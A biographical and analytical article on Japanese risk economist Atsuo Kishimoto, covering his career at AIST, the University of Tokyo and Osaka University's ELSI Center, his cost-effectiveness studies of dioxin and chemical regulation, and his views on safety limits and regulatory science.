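# Atsuo Kishimoto: from chemical risk analysis to Osaka University's ELSI Center

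## Career, posts and committee roles

Atsuo Kishimoto (岸本充生, born 1970) is a Japanese economist and risk researcher at Osaka University. He spent the first sixteen years of his career at national research institutes, where he estimated the dangers of chemicals and the cost of reducing them. In 2020 he became the first director of Osaka's Research Center on Ethical, Legal and Social Issues (ELSI Center), which works on problems that hinder the use of new technologies in society.

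Kishimoto's background in the economics of chemical risk makes him an unexpected choice for that job, but he said in an interview published by the ELSI Center (2021) that his subject kept getting wider. He started with chemicals and nanomaterials, took up radiation and natural disasters after the March 2011 earthquake and the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident, and later moved into AI and information technology. The kind of harm he studied changed too. Researchers can often count damage to health or the environment, but a loss of privacy or an infringement of human rights is much harder to measure. He does not attribute the shift to his own interests alone. In his view, risk research has spread because the range of "things we want to protect" has grown, both for individuals and for society.

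Kishimoto started out in risk assessment, which means estimating how likely and how severe a harm would be from data on the hazard and people's exposure to it. Kishimoto (2020), in *科学と政策の間をつなぐために*, uses the pesticide chlorpyrifos as an example. Assessors took a daily dose that had shown no ill effect in animal tests, 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and divided it by 100 to allow for differences between species and between people. They can then compare the result with people's actual intake.

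ELSI stands for ethical, legal and social issues (or implications). webあかし's *第12回 ELSIとデジタル立憲主義* (2026) traces the phrase to 1 October 1988, when the molecular biologist James Watson, newly in charge of the US Human Genome Project, told reporters that 3% of its research money should go to studying such questions. The Osaka University D3 Center now uses the term for all non-technical issues that can arise when a new technology is developed and brought into use.

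### From Kyoto to Osaka

| Years | Institution | Post |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Kyoto University, Graduate School of Economics | Doctorate in economics |
| 1998–2001 | Resources and environment institute under the trade ministry | Safety engineering department |
| 2001–2008 | AIST, Research Center for Chemical Risk Management | Researcher |
| 2008–2014 | AIST, Research Institute of Science for Safety and Sustainability | Research group leader |
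| 2014–2017 | University of Tokyo, Graduate School of Public Policy | Project professor |
| 2017– | Osaka University, Institute for Datability Science (D3 Center since 2024) | Professor and division head |
| 2020– | Osaka University, ELSI Center | Director (see below for 2026) |
| 2021– | Osaka University, infectious disease centre (CiDER) | Deputy division head |

Biographies disagree about the second row. Several, including the ELSI Center's, say Kishimoto joined AIST, the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, in 1998, but AIST in its present form dates only from 2001. According to the more exact Japanese text of the University of Tokyo's 2015 staff profile, *岸本 充生 Atsuo KISHIMOTO*, he began in the safety engineering department of an institute that belonged to the trade ministry's Agency of Industrial Science and Technology. He became an AIST researcher in 2001,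 when the government merged the agency's laboratories into the new institute. The shorter biographies and the English text of the Tokyo profile count the predecessor as part of AIST. The old agency also used the initials AIST in English, which probably added to the confusion. The ELSI Center's biography places his 1998 employer "at the Ministry of International Trade and Industry", which no longer existed when the new institute opened.

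The Tokyo profile could be read to mean that Kishimoto became a group leader in 2008, when he moved to the safety and sustainability institute. Grant records in NII's *Kishimoto Atsuo 岸本 充生*, an entry in the National Institute of Informatics' database of publicly funded research, list him as a senior researcher in 2009, a group leader in 2010, a senior researcher again in 2011 and a group leader in 2012 and 2013. Either his title changed back and forth or whoever filled in the forms recorded it inconsistently. Throughout these years he assessed the risks of chemicals and did economic analysis of environmental, safety and health rules.

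In 2014 he left the laboratories for the University of Tokyo, as a project professor (a fixed-term post) at the public policy school, with a second affiliation at the university's Policy Alternatives Research Institute. The move probably owed something to his work with a Tokyo group over the previous five years or so. The grant records list six projects that Kishimoto joined between 2009 and 2018, none of them as leader, and Hideaki Shiroyama, a University of Tokyo professor, led five of them. The first of the five, on how governments can manage policy for sustainability, began in 2009, and another, on risks that cut across several sectors, began in 2013. Later projects with Shiroyama dealt with security, global health and, from 2018, the international governance of information technology and biotechnology.

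Osaka University hired him in 2017 for its Institute for Datability Science. Kishimoto (2022), in *大阪大学 社会技術共創研究センター（通称ELSIセンター）の目指していること*, says the institute paired researchers at the university who had a lot of data but little skill in analysing it with others who had that skill. His role was to join the projects where personal data or privacy looked likely to cause problems, and he presents the ELSI Center as an extension of that work.

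The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *放射線審議会委員*, an early member list for one of his committees, shows that his first division at the institute already had "social technology" in its name. The ELSI Center later used the term (社会技術) for the know-how that closes the gap between a technology and society. The division still exists inside what is now the D3 Center, where it looks for ethical, legal and social issues in AI and the use of personal data, and works on rules and assessment methods to deal with them in advance.

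The ELSI Center opened in April 2020. According to webあかし, it was the start of a small boom, with several other Japanese universities setting up their own ELSI centres since. Kishimoto ran the new centre while keeping his professorship at the data institute, which he calls his home post.

Kishimoto later took on two more roles at Osaka University. He has worked at CiDER, the university's infectious disease centre, since 2021, according to Kishimoto (2024), *社会技術共創研究センターのご紹介と趣旨説明*. Osaka University's *KISHIMOTO Atsuo* lists him as deputy director of CiDER's division for scientific information and public policy and head of a unit in its information analysis team. He is also a principal investigator at PRIMe, a centre that combines organoids (small laboratory-grown versions of human tissue) with digital twins (computer models of a patient's body). According to PRIMe's *KISHIMOTO Atsuo*, his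 task is to identify the ethical and legal problems of this work early and build some of the answers into the technology itself. Other answers might become guidelines or require dialogue with patients and the public.

### Three periods, by his own count

In slides for a January 2020 workshop on energy and law, Kishimoto divided his career into three periods: materials, such as chemicals and nanomaterials, from 2001 to 2014; the risks "of every field" from 2014 to 2017; and information, such as big data and biometric identification, from 2017 on. The breaks between periods match his changes of employer, and he left out the years before 2001.

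The map is useful, but its divisions are a bit too neat. Kishimoto said in the later interview that he turned to radiation and disasters after March 2011, while he was still at AIST. His publications also cross the map's other divisions. His CiDER profile lists a 2016 review of the toxicity of carbon nanomaterials, from a time when, according to the map, he had finished with materials. It also lists a paper on the unintended side effects of digital technology from 2017, the year he arrived at Osaka. Some of this overlap is only the usual delay between research and publication, but he seems to have added fields more than he replaced them. In a profile for the Japan Science and Technology Agency, written after he became director of the ELSI Center, he still gave an economist's specialities: risk studies, policy evaluation and cost-benefit analysis. He also said there that he wanted to draw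 on experience in other fields to make assessing and managing risks beforehand a habit in the use of data.

Kishimoto's readership broadened along with his subject. The papers that Osaka University (2023) selects from 2020 and 2021 include one in the magazine of Japan's mechanical engineers and another in a business law monthly. In the latter, he explained why companies had begun to take an interest in ELSI.

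### Is he still director?

Kishimoto was probably still director of the ELSI Center in 2026, but this is not certain. In *大阪大学 社会技術共創研究センター（通称、ELSIセンター）*, Kishimoto (2025) gave his titles in March 2025 as professor and division head at the D3 Center and director of the ELSI Center. NII's grant database lists him for 2026 as professor at both centres and mentions no directorship. A government committee list of June 2026 gives only the D3 professorship. Neither omission is strong evidence that he had left the post, because the database records academic rank and committee lists often print one affiliation per person. Both sources confirm that he was still at Osaka in 2026, and the database also confirms that he still belonged to the ELSI Center.

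### Committees and outside roles

His longest-running government role is on the Policy Evaluation Council of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, where he has served since 2015. The council advises on how Japanese ministries evaluate their own policies, including through regulatory impact analysis, which estimates what a proposed rule will cost and achieve before it is adopted. Kishimoto has written a good deal on this kind of analysis. The ministry's *政策評価審議会名簿* (2026), the membership list for 1 June 2026, names him as one of four expert members, a category separate from the regular members. The ministry's *政策評価制度部会名簿* (2025) shows that a year earlier he also sat on the subcommittee that deals with the evaluation system itself.

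In 2017 he joined the Radiation Council, part of Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority. Several ministries set radiation limits for areas such as hospitals, nuclear plants and the transport of radioactive goods, and the council's job is to keep those limits technically consistent. Ministries must consult it before setting or changing a limit. Since a change in the law in April 2017, the council can also take up questions on its own initiative and send ministries its opinion. In 2023 its work included radon gas inside homes and radiation doses to the eyes of medical staff.

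The Radiation Council has at most twenty members, all part-time, on two-year terms that the Nuclear Regulation Authority can renew. The authority normally excludes anyone who has worked for a nuclear operator or reactor maker in the previous three years, and members must declare larger payments from the industry. The authority's *放射線審議会委員の任命* (2024) lists Kishimoto among sixteen members, most of them from radiation research, nuclear science or medicine, with a term that ended on 14 June 2025. The council compares safety limits and checks whether they are consistent, so Kishimoto's background was relevant even though he was an economist. He had spent much of his career studying how regulators decide on such limits.

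The 2015 Tokyo profile lists Kishimoto as a director of the Japanese risk research society (日本リスク研究学会), the academic association for his field. He spoke at several of its annual meetings and wrote the entries on risk governance and emerging risks for the encyclopedia of risk studies that the society edited in 2019. The Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research's *岸本 充生/Atsuo Kishimoto* (2024) lists him as research director at the foundation, a private think tank, as of December 2024.

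Kishimoto's record on AI is thin for the head of a centre that works on it. He was a member of a study group at CiNet, a brain research centre in Osaka, on whether the public would accept AI that infers what a person is perceiving from data on their brain activity. CiNet's *検討会メンバー 一覧* (2022) lists Ryuma Shineha, an associate professor at the ELSI Center, as chair, and the members included people from companies such as Ajinomoto and NTT Data. Three ministries and the Cabinet Office were observers, but this was a research group rather than a government council.

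Kishimoto is not listed as a member of three national AI panels: the Cabinet Office's expert panel on AI strategy (*人工知能戦略専門調査会 委員名簿*), the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' council on the "AI network society" (*ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 構成員*, 2025), and the same ministry's study group on AI governance (*ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 ＡＩガバナンス検討会 構成員*, 2026). Some of his colleagues and collaborators are members. Masaki Fukuda, a professor at the ELSI Center, is on the council, and Shiroyama, who led most of the grant projects Kishimoto joined, is in the study group. Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo, a co-author of his 2017 paper on digital side effects, is in the study group and on the Cabinet Office panel.

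## Putting a price on chemical safety, 1998 to 2014

Money spent on reducing one risk can't be spent on reducing another. Kishimoto built his early work on this point. A society that pays for expensive safety measures while cheap ones go unfunded ends up with more deaths than necessary, even if each measure looks sensible by itself. In *非死亡リスクを組み入れた費用効果分析(1)*, a paper comparing air pollution with car accidents, Kishimoto (1998) described the rule that follows, which is to work out what each policy costs per unit of risk removed and start with the cheapest. He returned to the idea in slides for a talk in January 2007, where he wrote that the choice is really between a cut in risk A and the cut in risk B that the same money could have bought.

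Kishimoto usually compared measures by the cost per life-year saved, which is the yearly cost of a measure divided by the years of life it saves each year. Using this figure doesn't require deciding what a life is worth. It only has to mean the same thing for every measure being compared, but that proved hard to achieve.

### The chemical risk centre

Kishimoto did most of this work at the Research Center for Chemical Risk Management, which AIST opened in 2001 under the environmental researcher Junko Nakanishi and planned to close after seven years. In her preface to the final report on the centre's main project, Nakanishi counts 30 detailed risk assessments of single substances or groups. NEDO, a state agency that funds industrial research, paid for 25 of them. The centre also worked with two partner organisations to produce 150 quicker assessments, meant only to identify substances that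 needed closer study.

Each detailed assessment traced a chemical from its sources through air, water or food to the people who took it in. For air, the centre built a computer model that estimated average concentrations across Japan on a five-kilometre grid. Named outside experts reviewed each assessment, and the centre printed their comments with its replies. Nakanishi wanted her staff to stop using phrases such as "there is no data" as excuses. She was proud of the result but thought the pace was hopeless, since Japan needed assessments of at least several hundred substances and the project had completed 25 in six years.

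In the final report, Kishimoto wrote the chapter on the solvent toluene and the guideline on economic analysis. The economic analysis usually came last, after an assessment had shown where a chemical came from and whom it reached. He could then ask which source was cheapest to clean up.

### A year of life at the incinerators

His best-known figures from this period are about dioxins, toxic compounds that form when rubbish burns. In January 1997 the government issued two-stage guidelines for municipal waste incinerators, with emergency measures for the dirtiest plants and stricter long-term measures for the rest. In *Cost Effectiveness of Reducing Dioxin Emissions from Municipal Solid Waste Incinerators in Japan* (2001), Kishimoto, Oka and colleagues examined what each stage achieved for its cost.

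They got the yearly costs from a telephone survey and model calculations. To work out the benefits, they first estimated how much less dioxin the plants would emit each year, then used a mathematical model to estimate how much this would reduce people's exposure. They applied a cancer slope factor, the added probability of cancer for each unit of dose, to get the number of cancers avoided per year, and converted those into years of life saved. The estimated cost per life-year saved was 7.9 million yen for the emergency measures and 150 million yen for the long-term ones.

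Some of the intermediate figures survive in an independent study, Muraki (村木, 2003), in *予防原則と費用効果からみたダイオキシン排出削減策の評価(2)*, which quotes them from a conference version of 2000.

| | Emergency measures | Long-term measures |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 114 | More than 1,600 |
| Target, nanograms per cubic metre of exhaust gas | 80 or less | 1 to 5 |
| Yearly cost | About 3.2 billion yen | 80.7 billion yen |
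| Dioxin cut per year | 900 grams | 2,100 grams |
| Cost per gram | 3.6 million yen | 38 million yen |
| Cost per life-year (2001 article) | 7.9 million yen | 150 million yen |

The long-term measures cost about 11 times as much per gram but 19 times as much per life-year. If the 2001 article kept the conference figures, a gram removed in the second stage saved a little over half as many life-years as a gram removed in the first. The difference might reflect where the plants stood and how many people lived near them, but this is a guess.

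The rise in cost per gram is easier to explain, because refitting a plant whose exhaust is already fairly clean removes less dioxin for the money. Muraki found this pattern in the six prefectures around Osaka and Kyoto, where refits cost 66 million yen per gram at plants that had started above 30 nanograms and 221 million at plants that had started at 5 or below. His overall figure for the long-term measures there, 96 million yen per gram, was well above Kishimoto's national one. Muraki had asked the plants for their costs and subtracted those unrelated to dioxin, while Kishimoto's group had inferred the necessary refits from exhaust readings and assumed that the refits would halve the concentrations. In both studies, the second stage was still much less cost-effective than the first.

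Muraki drew a different lesson from it. He argued that the government should have acted on precaution in 1990, before the evidence was complete, and should have started by making plants run their furnaces better. Better operation and maintenance later cut 70.7 grams a year in his region at almost no cost. This only partly challenges Kishimoto, because a ranking by cost would also put nearly free measures first, but it does show that such a ranking can come too late to be of much use.

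The programme plainly worked as pollution control. According to the Ministry of the Environment (2012), dioxin emissions from municipal and industrial incinerators fell by 98%, from 6,505 grams in 1997 to 146 grams in 2003. Kishimoto asked whether the last part of that reduction was worth the cost.

His answer depends heavily on the slope factor, as the 2001 abstract warns. Halving the factor would halve the number of cancers avoided and double the cost per life-year. The abstract adds that the results "should be considered as an upper limit" because dioxin may have a threshold, a dose below which it causes no cancer. For the costs, this seems to be the wrong way round. If there is a threshold, cutting the exposure of people already below it would prevent no cancers, so the measures would save fewer life-years for the same money, and each life-year would cost more than 7.9 or 150 million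 yen. "Upper limit" does fit the number of life-years saved, which may be the intended meaning. The centre's own version of the abstract keeps the warning about the slope factor but omits the remark about an upper limit.

### Chemicals against health care

To judge whether 150 million yen was a lot for a year of life, Kishimoto needed other measures to compare it with. In *The cost-effectiveness of life-saving interventions in Japan*, Kishimoto, Oka and Nakanishi (2003) collected figures for more than 50 measures from the literature on health, safety and the environment. They expressed each as the cost per life-year or per quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), which is a year of life weighted by the person's health, from 1 for full health down to 0 for death. Chemical controls were far more expensive than health care, and the paper's subtitle raises the question of whether chemical regulations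 "cost too much".

The authors rightly left that as a question. They said that their study had limitations and proposed a better way of counting illness as well as death. A measure that mainly prevents sickness looks like poor value if the calculation counts only years of life. A chemical rule may also protect rivers and wildlife, which neither unit includes. The whole argument also has a practical problem, because a city that cancels an incinerator refit does not give the money to a hospital. The comparison is strongest for a national government that could move funds between the two.

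Oka, his co-author on both papers, later valued one more year of life at 20 million yen, a figure taken from earlier surveys, in *Risk/Benefit Analysis of the Regulation of Foodstuffs Contaminated with Radioactive Substances* (2012). By that standard, the emergency dioxin measures cost less than they were worth, while the long-term ones cost over seven times what they were worth.

Such benchmarks come from asking people what they would pay to be safer. In 2005 Kishimoto published a survey of this kind with the economists Tsuge and Takeuchi. They asked people to choose between options that differed in price and in the risk of dying from an accident, cancer or heart disease, and put the value of a statistical life at 350 million yen. (A statistical life is the sum of many small risk reductions that would together prevent one death.) They concluded that analysts need not use different values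 for different kinds of risk, but should allow for when the reduction comes and who benefits. *Age, Health, and the Willingness to Pay for Mortality Risk Reductions* (Itaoka, Krupnick and colleagues, 2005) reports a range of 103 to 344 million yen from a separate survey in Shizuoka, slightly below Kishimoto's figure at its upper end. Tsuzuki and Kitano, in *Scenario-Specific Values of Statistical Life in Japan*, say it is still an open question whether one value suits all risks.

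In practice Kishimoto mostly avoided putting a yen value on lives. In a talk in January 2006 he said that textbooks treat cost-effectiveness analysis as second best, for use when the benefits cannot be turned into money, but that he found it more convenient for chemicals. He gave two examples from the centre's assessments of measures that companies had already taken. For 1,3-butadiene, an industrial gas linked to leukaemia, avoiding one cancer death had cost 190 to 270 million yen, about the same as for other measures. For the solvent dichloromethane, the companies had spent about 714 million yen a year to avoid 0.0013 deaths a year, or about 550 billion yen per death avoided. He said that money would have been better spent elsewhere unless the measures had side benefits.

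### Why cautious figures mislead

A year later, Kishimoto questioned the method behind figures like these. In *化学物質のリスクとベネフィットの評価はどこに向かうべきか？*, Kishimoto (2007) argued that there is no single correct way to assess a risk. The right method depends on what the result is for, just as the right car depends on whether someone hauls freight or shops at weekends.

He distinguished three uses of risk estimates. The first is setting a limit, for example on an air pollutant, and the second is screening a long list of chemicals to drop the harmless ones. Caution makes sense for both, because a limit should protect children and other sensitive people, and a substance that looks safe even on exaggerated assumptions can be dropped. The third is comparing risks with each other or with the cost of reducing them, which requires the most realistic estimate available.

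The centre had divided costs by risk figures made for setting limits. Kishimoto used an invented carcinogen with a unit risk of 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ to show what goes wrong with this. Unit risk is the added lifetime probability of cancer from breathing air that contains one microgram of a substance per cubic metre throughout life, here two in a million. Like most such figures, this one is cautious, chosen to cover highly sensitive people.

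To set a limit, the regulator picks an acceptable lifetime risk of one in 100,000 and divides:

10⁻⁵ ÷ (2.0 × 10⁻⁶) = 5.0 micrograms per cubic metre

So far there is nothing wrong. Now take a city of 3 million people whose air contains 4.5 micrograms, slightly under the limit. Multiplying the unit risk by the concentration and the population gives the number of cancers over a lifetime:

(2.0 × 10⁻⁶) × 4.5 × 3,000,000 = 27

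Suppose a control measure cuts emissions by a third and the concentration falls to 3.0 micrograms. The number of cancers then falls from 27 to 18. Avoiding 9 cancers over an 80-year lifetime works out to about 0.11 a year. If the measure costs 100 million yen a year, each cancer avoided costs about 890 million yen.

The figure of 27 cancers assumes that all 3 million residents are highly sensitive, which they are not. The true number is smaller, so the measure prevents fewer than 9. The cost estimate of 100 million yen, however, is an ordinary average, not a cautious figure. Dividing a realistic cost by an exaggerated benefit makes the measure look like better value than it is. If the average resident's risk were a quarter of the cautious figure, for instance, the cost per cancer avoided would be over 3.5 billion yen.

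If every chemical's risk were overstated by the same factor, the ranking among chemicals would stay the same. In the 2006 talk he had already shown how the ranking can change when the factors differ. Suppose the cautious risk estimate is twice the realistic one for substance A and ten times the realistic one for substance B. Using the cautious estimates, avoiding a cancer death costs 300 million yen for A and 100 million for B, so B should come first. Using the realistic estimates, it costs 600 million yen for A and 1 billion for B, so A should come first.

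The real range can be wider than that. For butadiene, estimates of the unit risk ran from 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.9 × 10⁻⁶, a factor of almost 20, and the centre's assessment had used the highest. The centre acknowledged in the assessment that the latest exposure estimates pointed to a different figure and that regulators might revise the risk downwards. For vinyl chloride, a raw material for plastics, a government committee had also chosen a figure near the top of the range. Kishimoto did not object to choosing a high figure to set a limit, but he did object to then using it to estimate the number of cancer cases in Japan.

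This criticism also applies to his own earlier papers. If the slope factor in the dioxin study was cautious, as such factors usually are, both stages of the clean-up cost more per life-year than he reported. The same correction would widen the gap between chemical controls and health care in the 2003 paper, since the chemical figures are the ones that tend to rest on cautious assumptions.

### "Risk assessment 2.0"

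Kishimoto called his alternative "risk assessment 2.0". The assessor gives a central estimate of the risk and the spread around it, and expresses all harm to health in a common unit such as the QALY. He warned that this would be more work, because the assessor could no longer fill each gap in the data with a cautious assumption. But he thought Japan would increasingly need it as the remaining risks got smaller and had to be traded off against one another. For example, a factory can burn off dilute solvent fumes, but the fuel for the burner adds carbon dioxide. Companies were also replacing officially listed chemicals with unlisted ones and reporting this as an improvement, mostly without checking that the substitute was any safer.

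He had tried the approach on toluene. He used a survey of printing workers to estimate how often symptoms such as rough skin or a weaker sense of smell occurred at different exposures, applied this to the much lower exposures of the general public, and weighted each symptom by its effect on quality of life. By his estimate, toluene caused a loss of 197 QALYs a year across Japan, of which sources inside buildings accounted for 159 and the big industrial emitters for 10. Fitting factories with equipment to burn off a tenth of the officially reported emissions would gain about 1.6 QALYs a year, at a cost of 270 to 810 million yen per QALY. Kishimoto admitted that some of his assumptions lacked firm foundations and that he had not yet worked out the spread around his estimate, one of the two things he was asking others to provide.

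A similar idea had just met opposition in the United States. In January 2006 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews other agencies' rules, published draft guidelines under which risk assessments would include central estimates and ranges alongside the usual cautious figures. Agencies that set limits, such as the Environmental Protection Agency, objected. Critics said the change would weaken protection for vulnerable people and the extra analysis would slow down new rules. In January 2007, the month of Kishimoto's talk, the US National Academies reviewed the draft, called it "fundamentally flawed" and recommended that the White House withdraw it.

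Kishimoto thought both sides were assuming there must be one right method. He argued that agencies should keep cautious figures for setting limits and write separate guidelines for comparing costs and risks. He hoped Japan could take the lead, since it had less of a tradition to defend. His proposal answers the worry about limits fairly well. It does less for vulnerable people when the comparison decides which measures go ahead, because an average can hide a small group at high risk. In 2006 he had suggested taking such groups out of the main calculation and examining separately whether they were being treated fairly, but he did not say how much weight that second check should have. He more or less conceded the complaint about delay by saying that 2.0 was harder work.

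He was also less devoted to efficiency than these calculations suggest. In a 2004 paper on regulatory impact analysis, he wrote that Japan should do such analysis mainly so the government could explain a rule to the people it affects, and only secondly to prove that the benefits exceed the costs.

### Nanomaterials

Kishimoto faced a different problem with nanomaterials, which are made of extremely small particles or fibres. In the 2000s, companies wanted to sell products containing them before anyone had settled how to test their safety. An AIST profile of him published in about 2005 already lists the "social implications and risk governance of nanotechnology" among his research subjects.

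On a staff page written after he moved to Tokyo, Kishimoto recalled "numerous instances" at AIST in which safety or ethical, legal and social issues had held up new materials and products. Some developers had to stop because they could not convince their own management or quality assurance department that the product was safe. He named no companies or products, so it is hard to tell how common this was. In the 2003 paper, the concern was that Japan might be paying too much for its chemical rules. Here it was that firms could be stuck because nobody knew which rules applied, and he counted uncertain legal status as a business risk in itself. He wrote that almost all of Japan's existing safety rules were hurried reactions to something that had gone wrong, and that they tended to go too far. He wanted researchers to look for gaps in regulation as early as possible in a product's development,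 and to agree on a procedure for showing that the product was safe enough to sell.

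## What lies between science and policy

After the Fukushima Daiichi accident, people in Japan had to live by safety limits that most had never heard of. The government used 20 millisieverts of radiation a year as its standard for evacuation, and 1 millisievert as its goal for cleaning up and the basis for new food limits. Many people mistook 1 millisievert for the border between safe and dangerous. Radiation specialists knew that it was not, as Futatsugawa (二ツ川, 2015) pointed out in a review of a paperback by Kishimoto and three colleagues about such numbers.

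The book *基準値のからくり* (2014), roughly "how safety limits really work", covers limits on everything from the legal drinking age, use-by dates, tap water and air pollution to the 15 centimetres that train passengers should keep between a mobile phone and a pacemaker. It defines safety as the absence of unacceptable risk, which does not mean zero risk. Research alone therefore cannot set a limit, because it can estimate a risk but cannot settle whether people should accept it. If regulators held arsenic to a lifetime cancer risk of one in 100,000, a common benchmark for pollutants, people would have to give up hijiki seaweed and even rice.

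The definition of safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk" comes from Guide 51, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish for people who write safety standards. ISO and IEC later changed the wording to "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". In *On the Change of the Definition of "Safety" in the ISO/IEC Guide 51*, Kishimoto and Hirai (2015) concluded that the meaning seemed to be the same.

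*基準値の科学* by Murakami (村上, 2015), one of the book's co-authors, traces the origins of the two radiation figures, neither of which marks a dose at which harm begins. The 20 millisieverts comes from limits for people who work with radiation, which the International Commission on Radiological Protection justified in 1990 mainly with a Royal Society report on how much risk of death a worker might tolerate. According to that report, an annual risk of one in 100 was too high, but one in 1,000 was not totally unacceptable if the worker knew about the risk and gained from it, and someone had taken steps to reduce it. The limit for the general public was first set in 1954 at a tenth of the workers' limit. The commission later dropped the one-tenth rule and defended 1 millisievert by pointing to how much natural radiation varies from region to region.

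Kishimoto had already been trying to broaden the idea of safety. In *Redefining safety in the era of risk trade-off and sustainability*, Kishimoto (2013) argued that the visible dangers had shrunk, while reducing them further had become expensive and often created new risks. Measures against global warming, for example, might harm people's health. He wanted a common framework for debating different kinds of risk that would also cover effects further away or later in time.

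### Chlorpyrifos: what the animals showed

In his January 2020 lecture, Kishimoto examined the daily intake of the pesticide chlorpyrifos that regulators consider acceptable. He focused on two of the many animal tests behind it. Both lasted two years. In one, researchers fed the pesticide to rats, with 60 males and 60 females at each dose. They saw harm at 1.0 and 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, but none at 0.05 or 0.1. In the other, they fed it to beagles, with four males and four females at each dose. At 1.0 milligrams and above, the activity of an enzyme in the dogs' red blood cells fell by 20% or more. At 0.1, they saw no harm.

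The division by 100 then takes two steps:

0.1 ÷ 10 (people may be more sensitive than animals) = 0.01

0.01 ÷ 10 (some people are more sensitive than others) = 0.001 milligrams per kilogram a day

Both factors of ten are conventions, not values measured for chlorpyrifos. The 0.1 comes from tests, but it also depends on the doses and number of animals the researchers chose. In both tests the next dose up was ten times higher, so harm could begin anywhere between the two. If the researchers had also tried 0.5 milligrams and seen no effect, the same calculation would have given an acceptable intake five times as high. If an effect occurs in one dog in twenty, a group of eight would show no cases about two times out of three.

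Kishimoto therefore objected to the usual Japanese term for the 0.1 figure, 無毒性量 ("non-toxic amount"). He said it was close to a mistranslation, since the researchers had merely not observed any harm. The limit can still be a reasonable one, because a hundredfold margin leaves plenty of room for error and regulators have to use some number. But an official who says that science has shown 0.001 milligrams to be safe leaves out most of how that number was set.

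The conventions are easier to see with carcinogens that damage genes, for which regulators assume that no dose is free of risk. In 1996 a government council chose a lifetime risk of one in 100,000 as its "immediate target" for air pollutants. Regulators then applied the same target to tap water but not to everything else, as Kishimoto's list in the lecture shows.

| Carcinogen | Where people meet it | What regulators do |
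|---|---|---|
| Benzene | Outdoor air | Set a limit at a risk of one in 100,000 |
| Trihalomethanes | Tap water | Set a limit at a risk of one in 100,000 |
| Madder colour | Food additive | Ban it |
| Mould toxins | Food | Keep levels as low as reasonably achievable |
| Acrylamide | Cooked food | Compare people's intake with the dose that harms animals, and keep levels low |
| Various impurities | Medicines | Weigh the risk against the benefit |
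| Many natural components | Food | Apparently leave them alone |

Much of the difference seems to depend on whether someone added the substance deliberately and whether people have always eaten it. Neither reason comes from toxicology, though both may be good ones. Japan's Food Safety Commission estimated that aflatoxin M1, a mould toxin in milk, poses a typical lifetime cancer risk of two to five in ten million, far below the benchmark for air. It set no limit but still asked producers to keep the level as low as they reasonably could. Kishimoto wanted to know how anyone was supposed to apply that request.

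### A seawall in Miyagi

His other example came from the coast that the 2011 tsunami hit. In July 2013 the governor of Miyagi told reporters that the prefecture had set the height of its new seawalls on proper scientific grounds. The planned height for one stretch of the Karakuwa peninsula was 9.9 metres.

Planners had first decided how much protection to buy by choosing which kind of tsunami to stop. They chose the kind that comes once in several decades to a few centuries, not the largest kind, which comes once in several hundred to a thousand years. To estimate the wave height of the more frequent kind, they had about three data points from past tsunamis and a simulation of one assumed event, and they took the highest value, a little over 5 metres. They raised this to 8.9 metres to allow for water piling up against a wall, then added a safety margin of 1 metre, which made it 9.9 metres.

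Under the guidelines, the authority was then to consider the environment, the landscape, cost, upkeep, ease of construction and public use before setting the final height. According to Kishimoto, in practice the final height equalled the calculated one.

The planners later lowered the wall. Kishimoto's version of the revised calculation has one input crossed out and a starting height of 4 metres. This gives a water level of 7.1 metres and a wall of 8.1 metres. The wall became 1.8 metres lower after the wave height was reduced by a bit more than a metre, and the round 1-metre margin did not change.

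He asked his audience whether this was risk assessment or risk management, that is, whether somebody had corrected an estimate or made a different choice. The procedure makes that hard to answer. The guidelines allowed people to argue openly for a lower wall on grounds of landscape or cost. If planners skip that step, anyone who wants a lower wall has to dispute the data instead, and a disagreement about how the coast should look becomes a disagreement about past tsunamis.

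### Trans-science and regulatory science

Kishimoto called this middle ground "trans-science", a term the American physicist Alvin Weinberg coined in 1972 for questions that people can pose in scientific terms but cannot answer through science. Researchers could answer some of these, such as what very low doses of radiation do to the body, if they had unlimited time and money. Kishimoto also included most social science, where the outcome depends on how people behave, and decisions about science policy itself.

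Scientists should say when they don't know something, but officials still have to decide how high to build the wall. Kishimoto advised his audience to stop pretending that science has settled everything, and to stop falling back on "we don't know" or "it was a political decision". Somebody has to explain the steps between the science and the decision, and he called this the heart of risk communication.

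Those steps require what Kishimoto calls "regulatory science". His working definition is a new kind of science that produces answers to policy questions. Murakami gives an early example. In 1958 the radiation commission assumed that leukaemia cases rise in proportion to the total dose, although it knew that there might be a threshold or that the body might recover. It cared more about having a rule for managing radiation than about finding the true cancer rate.

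Murakami adds that such risk figures are indicators for management, not forecasts of how many people will fall ill. This is in tension with Kishimoto's 2007 talk, because an analyst who compares the cost of different measures needs such a forecast.

To organise the middle ground he proposed regulatory impact analysis, the method he had been recommending since his years on chemicals. He set out these steps in the lecture:

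1. Predict what will happen if the government does nothing.
2. Draw up several options, such as voluntary action by industry and two different limits.
3. Estimate what each option would cost and what it would achieve.
4. Choose the target in the light of those estimates.
5. Check afterwards what the rule really cost and how well it worked.

People with a stake in the matter, including ordinary citizens, should take part as well.

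The order of the steps matters. The limit is set at the fourth step, after somebody has looked at the alternatives, whereas the acceptable intake for chlorpyrifos is calculated by division before anyone has asked about costs. For Karakuwa, the analysis might have compared the cost and expected loss of life for 8.1 metres, 9.9 metres and moving houses uphill. The planners would still have had to make a judgement, but residents could have seen what it was.

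It is less clear how far this works outside a few well-studied fields. In *科学と政策の間のギャップの可視化と橋渡し* (2021), Kishimoto looked at the response to the coronavirus pandemic and found that the relationship between science and policy was still uncertain. He wrote that most fields have no established method for connecting the two.

### Does honesty cost trust?

This candour could backfire. *政策形成における科学* (2010), an article on the integrity of science in policymaking, says that governments rely on scientific expertise because society trusts it to be neutral and objective. If an official admits that the factors of ten are rules of thumb, one group may demand a factor of a hundred and another a factor of two. Murakami's article gives a reason to take this seriously, since he thinks that a limit people do not trust makes them anxious, even if their reasons are irrational, and that this anxiety is itself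 a serious risk.

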